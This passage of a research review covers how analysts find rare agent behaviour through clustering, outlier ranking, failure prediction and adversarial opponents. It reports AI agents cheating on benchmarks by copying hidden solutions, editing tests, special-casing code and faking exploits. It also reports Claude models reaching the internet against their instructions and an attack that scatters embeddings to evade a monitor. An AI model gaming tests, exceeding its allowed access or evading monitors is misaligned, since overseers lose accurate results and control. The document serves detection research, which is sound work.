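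Dividing the densities instead of subtracting them would rank the lookups first, since they are 20 times as dense for model A as for the others, compared with 3 times for planning. But ratios become very large wherever the other models have almost no actions, so a single stray action could rank first. Subtraction avoids this but gives little weight to anything rare in every group, including the one under study.

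To rank the actions, the program starts with the one that has the largest density difference. It then repeatedly picks the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The weight is 1 where the group is most overrepresented, 0.1 where there is no difference, and 0 where the group is most underrepresented. After a reviewer has seen one lookup, a second lookup with a weight of 1 at a distance of 0.05 scores only 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. An unremarkable action with a weight of 0.1 at a distance of 2 scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the reviewer sees it first. This keeps the list from repeating the same behavior.

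### A flaw in a coding benchmark

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and has an agent write it again. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it, a group of history lookups stood out for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark had a previously unknown flaw. It left the original code in the project's stored history, and the agent was finding and copying it.

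OpenHands, which had run these tests, removed the history and reran them. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports that MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, while its runtime rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. Four other models lost 12 to 13 percentage points each.

The evidence is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the other four. All the scores are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the others solved two fewer, which can easily happen by chance when an agent repeats a test this small. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner, also finished faster after the fix, which you wouldn't expect from a model that had lost a shortcut.

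A simpler check might also have exposed the flaw. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise analysts to read successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. MiniMax-M2.5 took less than half as long as any of the other four models whose scores fell. But speed alone wouldn't have shown what the shortcut was, and some shortcuts don't save time.

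### Two exploits found again

Hodoscope also surfaced two previously reported kinds of cheating. One was the kind of history lookup that the judge had called routine. It came from SWE-bench, where agents fix known bugs in real software. The model iQuest-Coder-V1 had run on outdated setups that left later fixes visible, and its lookups formed a clear group on the map.

The other was on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared a single model's behavior, GPT-5's, on the impossible tasks and on the original versions. Several tactics appeared in separate places on the map. GPT-5 changed the tests, added special cases to its code to satisfy them, or had the program keep track of earlier calls so that it could return the answer a test expected.

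Each of the three investigations took the researchers less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. However, Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they knew what cheating on it could look like. They say they found the SWE-bench exploit without using what was already known about it, but only the Commit0 behavior was new to everyone.

### A direct test against clustering

Zhong and colleagues then compared several methods of ordering the actions, measuring how many a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misbehavior. They wrote strict rules to identify clear cases, such as changing a test file. They ran each method ten times, each time with a random half of each group's actions and a new map. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed case.

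| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Dense areas first, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread across the map, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| HDBSCAN, tuned with the answers | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope was the best or joint best on all three. Removing the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the average rose from 4 to 62. On the other two, reading the densest areas first worked almost as well, probably because the agents' lookups were so similar that they formed a dense area of their own.

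The summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. Without them, finding the first case took about ten times as many actions, no better than going through them in random order. The quality of the language models mattered much less. When cheaper, older models wrote and embedded the summaries, the first case still came within about the first four actions. Even with the better models, processing the 11,855 actions from SWE-bench cost only about $35.

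The misbehavior wasn't very rare in any of these tests. It made up 17.3% of the target group's actions on Commit0, 1.1% on ImpossibleBench and 3.3% on SWE-bench. That is why reading actions in random order worked fairly well. At a rate of 3.3%, a reader would find the first bad action after about 30 on average.

The test also assumes that the reviewer recognizes misbehavior on sight, which the judge in the earlier example didn't. A reviewer who misses the first case may have to read much further down the list to find another. The first 20 actions in Hodoscope's list included an average of 5.6 confirmed cases on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench.

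### Why HDBSCAN did worse than chance on SWE-bench

In this test, Zhong and colleagues also used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and treats isolated points as noise, to compare groups. They fitted its clusters to the other groups' actions on the two-dimensional map, measured how well each of the target group's actions fit those clusters, and ranked the worst-fitting actions first.

They also gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the minimum cluster size that worked best on each benchmark. The best sizes differed so much that an analyst without the answers would have had little chance of guessing them.

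This method ranks an action by how much it differs from the other groups' actions, regardless of whether the target group did it once or a hundred times. One-off oddities can therefore rank above the pattern the analyst wants to find. On SWE-bench, where each run had about 2,000 target actions, fewer than 90 such oddities would be enough to push the first lookup down to position 87, if they fitted the other models' clusters worse than the lookups did. Spreading the review across the map also favors isolated actions, and its poor results suggest that most isolated actions in these data were harmless.

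A second reason may be that the other models sometimes consulted a project's history for ordinary purposes, so the copied solutions could have fit well into a cluster of those lookups. Hodoscope would still have detected that iQuest-Coder-V1 consulted the history much more often.

This result is fair evidence against using HDBSCAN to rank outliers, but weaker evidence against clustering in general. An analyst could instead cluster all the models' actions together, then sort the clusters by how much more often one model appears in them than the others. The lookups on SWE-bench would probably rank high, since they were numerous, similar and concentrated in one model. Zhong and colleagues don't report testing this.

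### What a comparison between groups can't show

Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and someone has to choose them well. If every model on Commit0 had copied the old code equally often, the lookups would have differed little or not at all between models and blended in with ordinary work. Comparing Commit0 with another coding benchmark might then have exposed them, because they would have been specific to Commit0. But an analyst would have had to try that comparison without knowing what it would reveal.

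Very rare behavior is harder still. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehavior in very few trajectories, such as a single run, may not form a visible cluster. The smoothing in step 4 shows why. They set the width of each hill to

h = 1.06 · σ · n^(−1/5)

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's dots along the narrower side of the map and n is the number of actions. For the 4,006 actions of iQuest-Coder-V1, h is about 0.2σ. On a square map with evenly spread dots, 79 actions at the same spot would add a hill about as high as the average density of the whole map. One action would add a bump about 1% as high. The reviewer would have no reason to click there.

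A longer recording doesn't make an odd action easier to see, because the action's share of the total stays the same or shrinks. If the same odd action appears several times in a single run, it may form a small visible group, but the analyst has to notice that all the dots in the group come from one run.

Misbehavior that a reviewer finds can be added to an automatic judge's instructions as a warning. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to a judge's instructions, which helped the weaker judges. GPT-4.1 went from catching 36% of cheating runs to 44%, with false alarms held at 5% of honest runs. But GPT-5.4-mini, which was a much better judge without the examples, dropped from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have narrowed its attention to those tricks. A discovery from clustering therefore won't always help as an instruction, and its effect on the judge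 needs to be tested.

### Clustering with a rule in hand

Some misbehavior is invisible in any single trajectory. For example, a person might split a cyberattack across six conversations, asking for one harmless-looking piece in each. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues look for such cases with a system called Meerkat. It arranges the trajectories in a tree of clusters and gives the tree to a language-model agent, along with a plain-language rule, such as a ban on combining the answers to do harm. The agent opens clusters, compares their members and scores each trajectory.

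The hardest tests had six harmful conversations among almost 600 ordinary ones. Stein and colleagues scored the results by average precision, which is 1 if all six are at the top of the ranking and about 0.02 for a random order. Meerkat reached 0.142 on requests about biology, while a judge that read one conversation at a time scored near zero. This is an improvement, but most of the conversations near the top of a ranking with that score would still be harmless.

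Meerkat found cheating in real test results. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it identified cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times as many as earlier audits had suggested. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it showed that the software around the top-ranked agent had been supplying the agent with answers. When Stein and colleagues replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the agent's score fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and its rank from first to fourteenth.

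Because someone has to state the rule, Meerkat mostly finds unknown cases of a known kind of problem. With a broad rule, it can still find unexpected behavior. On BountyBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, it found an agent that had satisfied the automatic checker with a fake demonstration instead of a real attack. This was the first documented case of cheating on that benchmark.

An attacker can also disrupt its clusters. Stein and colleagues added specially computed text to each harmful conversation to scatter their embeddings. On ten cyberattack cases, average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01, close to that of a random order. The attack required full access to the embedding model, so it would be harder against a private one. But related trajectories can end up in different clusters even without an attack, for example because they use different vocabulary.

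### Rare cases in other recent work

Many studies of agent trajectories remove rare behavior before looking for patterns, often for good reasons. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* examines stable habits that distinguish one model from another. From its 345,667 trajectories, it drops every combination of model, task and surrounding software with fewer than ten runs, then samples at most 30 runs from each of the rest. A behavior that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 26% chance of appearing in a random sample of 30. The study then discards any feature whose average depends on a few influential trajectories. The result is a reasonable description of how a model usually behaves, but it could not reveal a rare exploit.

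Another approach is to keep the odd steps but give them all the same label. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) use an agent's steps to predict whether it will succeed at a task. They record up to 50 runs of each task and cluster the steps using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of five. Every step left over goes into a single outlier state. A trick that appears once in each of four of 50 runs (8%) therefore can't get its own state unless it clusters with similar steps. It may share the outlier label with crashes, typing errors and unrelated tricks.

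This does little harm to the predictions. On one benchmark, a simple classifier given only the sequence of states gave a successful run a higher score than a failed one about 95% of the time. But an analyst looking for new behavior would do better to cluster the leftover steps again, or at least read them.

Merging clusters is less drastic than deleting them, but it can also hide rare behavior. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (Soroka, Chopra et al., 2025) groups conversations by what the user wanted. It uses k-means with more clusters than needed, then has a language model decide which ones to merge, based on ten randomly chosen summaries from each. If 2% of the conversations in a cluster differ from the rest, there is an 82% chance that the ten summaries include none of them.

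The method also assumes that failures are rare, because people would notice frequent ones anyway. But Soroka and colleagues don't expect failures to form clusters. They train a separate model on conversations that are mostly complete, and use it to predict whether each conversation should end where it does. If the model continues the conversation, the user's request was probably unfinished. They test this by cutting off complete conversations at random points, but these failures are more clear-cut than an agent confidently finishing with the wrong result.

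Language models can also build categories directly, without computing distances. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a social science method in which researchers label individual incidents, group the labels and keep revising the groups as they read more. One model labels what happens in each trajectory and saves a short quotation as evidence. Other models combine the labels into categories and compare these with an existing list, merging wherever they can.

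On three benchmarks, the resulting lists covered between 74% and 91% of the types of failure that human experts had identified. They also included types the experts had missed, such as the agent announcing a change of plan but never carrying it out, or taking no action when one is required.

Both failures are subtle, but not necessarily rare. The procedure stops once two rounds in a row bring almost no new categories. If each round covers 20 trajectories, a behavior that occurs in 1% of trajectories has a 67% chance of being absent from both rounds. Because the procedure favors merging, it may also put an unfamiliar behavior in the nearest familiar category. But unlike many clustering methods, it keeps the original labels and quotations, so someone can go back and look for behavior that was merged too soon.

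### Clustering at an AI company

Anthropic clusters users' conversations with its Claude models on a much larger scale. Its system began as *Clio* (2024), a tool for finding patterns across millions of conversations without exposing anyone's private messages. Anthropic later renamed it Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 let three outside research groups use it for their own studies. One of them, METR, received results from about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, a coding agent.

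Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a system in which Claude reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions about it, such as what the user is working on. The system embeds the answers, groups them with k-means and has Claude describe each group. It drops or merges any group with too few conversations or users, because a very small group might identify someone. As a result, the researchers can't see a strange episode that happened to only one person. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially.

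Clustering can hide rare behavior, and it can also make ordinary behavior look alarming. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. The instructions for describing groups also favor clear statements of harm, so agreeing with a user may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic removed one set of results from a study by Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions.

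The groups also change when the system runs again on the same data, so Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to learn what each category contains. A cluster labeled "agent ignores instructions" is worth investigating, but its size is not a reliable count of how often agents do this.

Anthropic's published account of how it found a few extremely rare incidents describes searching transcripts rather than clustering them. In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models had broken into real systems on the internet, although their instructions said they had no internet access. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude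 review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The second scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs in total, about one in 69 million of the transcripts scanned. This search worked because the investigators already knew what to look for. K-means clustering with a minimum group size of ten would have dropped or merged these runs, even if all seven had landed in their own group.

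## What can find the strategies that clustering misses?

Clustering only sorts behavior that someone has already recorded. In the example of a thousand episodes with two forks, the ten left-down episodes are in the data, but a program may merge them with a common strategy. If there were only one or two, they would hardly form a group and could be mistaken for recording errors. The agent never went right and then up, perhaps because no situation gave it a reason to. Better ways of choosing which episodes to read can help find the merged and one-off ones. To see behavior that isn't in the data, someone has to run the agent in new situations.

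### Reading the oddest episodes first

Outlier ranking scores each trajectory by how badly it fits the rest, and a person reads from the top of the list. This can find an episode that occurred only once. It also produces many false alarms, because most outliers have uninteresting causes, such as crashed runs or broken logs. Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, give the example of an astronomer with a huge set of sky images. About 0.1% of the objects don't fit current theories, but 99% of those are uninteresting, for example because a sensor failed. Even a program that flagged exactly the objects that don't fit would therefore return mostly useless ones.

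Outlier ranking can also miss a small group altogether. Pelleg and Moore illustrate this with 2,000 points in the shape of a large X and 100 points in a small circle. A program that fits two Gaussian clouds uses one for each arm of the X and counts the circle as part of an arm. The points that fit worst are at the tips of the X, so a person who labels the worst 35 sees none from the circle. Refitting the clouds with those labels and taking the next 35 doesn't help either. Outlier ranking can likewise miss a rare strategy that differs from a common one at a single step, because its episodes look fairly ordinary overall.

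### Letting a person's labels steer the search

Rare-category detection looks for at least one example of every kind of behavior, not for the most extreme cases. Pelleg and Moore's version alternates between a program and a person:

1. The program fits a mixture of clouds to the data.
2. For each cloud, it lists the points that belong there, starting with those that fit that cloud worst. It then takes points from the top of each list in turn.
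3. A person sorts these points into categories, adding new ones as needed.
4. The program refits the clouds using the labels, and the cycle repeats.

The separate lists make small groups visible. An ordinary outlier score adds up the probabilities from all the clouds, weighted by size, so a point near a large cloud rarely looks improbable. In the example with the X, the separate lists include two points from the circle, and labeling those two correctly lets the program separate the shapes perfectly. Labels also help with false alarms, because the program can learn, for instance, that satellite trails are a category the person has already seen.

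In a sky survey of 1.4 million objects, a person using the method would have to label 250 before seeing one from the smallest category, which had 24 members. In random order, it would take about 58,000. In another data set, where the smallest category had only about four of 43,500 records, the method needed five rounds to show an example of every category, while outlier ranking needed 11. But on a very noisy set of measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, random order seemed best in the long run.

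For someone who wanted only the smallest category in the sky survey, all 250 labels were false alarms. That many labels can be done quickly if each takes seconds, but reading 250 long runs of a language-model agent could take weeks. The experiments also used a simulated person and relied on the assumption that one example is enough to recognize a category. None of the data came from AI agents.

*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) looks for places where the density of points changes sharply over a short distance, assuming that common behavior thins out smoothly. This suits a tight group within a common one, such as ten nearly identical left-down episodes at the edge of a broad group of left-up episodes. It wouldn't help with a single episode, because one point can't form a dense region.

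Kongmanee, Chignell and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning of Distributional Properties can Supplement Human Labeling*, study how to detect people who email confidential data out of an organization. They note that humans usually have to label cases to reduce false alarms, and that it's still uncertain which score should determine the order of labeling.

### Learning where an agent is likely to fail

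Neither kind of reading can find behavior that isn't in the recordings. Recording more episodes at random is slow when the behavior is rare, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, choose the situations in which to test an agent. They train a network to estimate the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting situation x:

f(x) = P(failure | start x)

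A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples for this training, so the team uses failures from earlier in the agent's own training, when it was weaker. To search for a failure, the program draws many ordinary starting situations, runs the agent from the one with the highest f(x), and repeats this until the agent fails.

The tests used a simulated car that should not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that should not fall over. The table gives the median for five agents in each task.

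| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes with the predictor | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The savings in time are smaller because training the predictor also takes time. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes of training, so it was about 61 times faster overall. A simpler method, rerunning the starts that had led to failures during training, took about 10,000 episodes and in one case found nothing.

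A search that concentrates on difficult starts makes failures look far too common. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each result:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ c_t · p(x_t) / q(x_t), summed over n runs

Here c_t is 1 if run t failed and 0 if it didn't, p(x) is how likely start x is in ordinary use, and q(x) is how likely the search is to pick it. Suppose icy roads make up 0.1% of ordinary starts but 10% of a search with 1,000 runs. Each failure on ice then counts as 0.01 of a failure. If the car fails in 50 of the 100 icy runs and in no others, the estimated failure rate in ordinary use is 50 × 0.01 / 1,000, or 0.05%.

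Estimating the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing. Uesato and colleagues take this as a sign that the search covers all the ways the agent can fail. The result suggests that the search doesn't just find the same failure repeatedly, but it could miss a type that makes up only 5% of all failures without much effect on the estimate.

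The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to how the final agent fails, so it would have trouble with a failure that first appears late in training, as box surfing did in hide-and-seek. Someone also has to define failure in advance, so it would miss an agent that succeeds in a strange way. Because it draws only ordinary starting situations, it won't find behavior that appears only when an opponent does something very unusual.

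### How bad players beat the best Go programs

An opponent trained against one particular agent can create situations that ordinary play never does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play. They trained a new network in games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the network began to win. The network could consult the copy it was playing to predict that copy's replies.

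The first opponent they trained tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. The team then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and repeated the search. The new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97% of games even when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Training the new opponent took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

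Both opponents are bad at Go and lose to amateurs. They beat KataGo because it makes a blunder that most people would avoid. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often drops only one move before it loses the ring. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program online without help from a computer.

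People had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Clustering its ordinary games would probably not have revealed them either, because self-play produced so few useful examples of the rings that KataGo's developers later had to add such positions to its training.

In cooperative games, an adversary can make a team fail without learning anything about its partner. In a coin-collecting game from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a standard adversary collected no coins, so every team scored zero. A new method that discourages such sabotage revealed that one agent expects others to pass it clockwise. A habit like this may be present in every ordinary episode, in which case it wouldn't form its own cluster.

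### What the defenses achieved

From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions with rings. A version from May 2023 won all 50 test games against the original ring attack. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then included more examples. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

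| Defense | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, late 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

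The defenses protected well against attacks that KataGo had already faced, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But none of the defenses stopped new attacks. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because an agent that always plays its equal may never explore such positions.

Training with a varied population may help, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two-player training methods, including ones that use populations, generally made agents for the fighting game Street Fighter harder to exploit. But for every agent, a new opponent trained against it still learned to beat it in more than half of their games.

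Go players still talk about the weakness. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, the champion Ke Jie remarked in a livestream that people can beat top Go programs by pretending to play like fools, but his remark was not a test of the claim.

The search also kept finding ring attacks. The attackers in all nine rounds used them, with differences that look minor to a person but were enough to defeat KataGo. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online article about this research, KataGo's developer noted that the separately trained attack and the attack on the vision transformer were ring attacks too. The exception in the table is the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't retake because the rules forbid repeating a position. So a search can be very good at finding one weakness and still reveal little about how many others exist.

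### Two testers against the capture-the-flag agents

People can also search for weaknesses. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to play capture the flag against a pair of trained agents on a complex map the agents had not seen in training. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their own runs to avoid them.

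When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents may well have preferred certain routes on those maps too, but the testers had no time to learn them. The agents' weakness on the fixed map was therefore real but hard to exploit elsewhere, unlike the ring attack, which works against several Go programs. The study had only two testers, so it can't show how often other people would have found a better plan.

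The clusters from the same study were unlikely to show these routes, because they grouped two-second segments of play.

### Combining clustering with search

Clustering can show where to search, and search can supply examples that clustering lacks. An analyst could combine them in a cycle:

1. Cluster the recorded trajectories and read some from each cluster to learn the common strategies.
2. Look for areas with few trajectories, and for situations or opponents that could lead there.
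3. Run the agent in those situations, using a failure predictor or a trained opponent to choose among them.
4. Add the new trajectories, mark where they came from, and cluster again.

In the example with the forks, no episode goes right and then up. An analyst could block the lower route after a right turn and see what the agent does. If it goes up, right-up is a strategy the agent has but never needed. If it stands still, that is also new behavior worth recording.

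Adding the new trajectories can make a rare strategy easier to cluster, because k-means can separate a larger group even when it is closer to the others. The cluster's size then no longer shows how common the strategy is. An analyst who knows how often each starting situation occurs in ordinary use can correct for this by weighting the episodes as Uesato and colleagues do, but has no such frequency for a specially trained opponent.

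Thin areas can also be misleading. Some are empty because the behavior is impossible, and others fill up with crashes and aimless movement, which again produce false alarms. If the description of the trajectories leaves out what makes a strategy different, as in the box-surfing example, the area containing that strategy won't look thin.

Clustering could also show when a search is repeating itself. If Tseng and colleagues' attacks had all been in one cluster, a program could have rewarded the next attacker for winning in a different way. Quality-diversity search does something similar by keeping the best solution of each type, not just the best overall. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses it in a system called MADRID to find situations where trained agents do badly, without training an opponent.

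MADRID comes closest to the combined approach, but none of these studies tested the full cycle of clustering, searching and clustering again. A fair test would give the cycle and random testing the same number of episodes and the same amount of reading time, then compare how many deliberately hidden strategies each finds.
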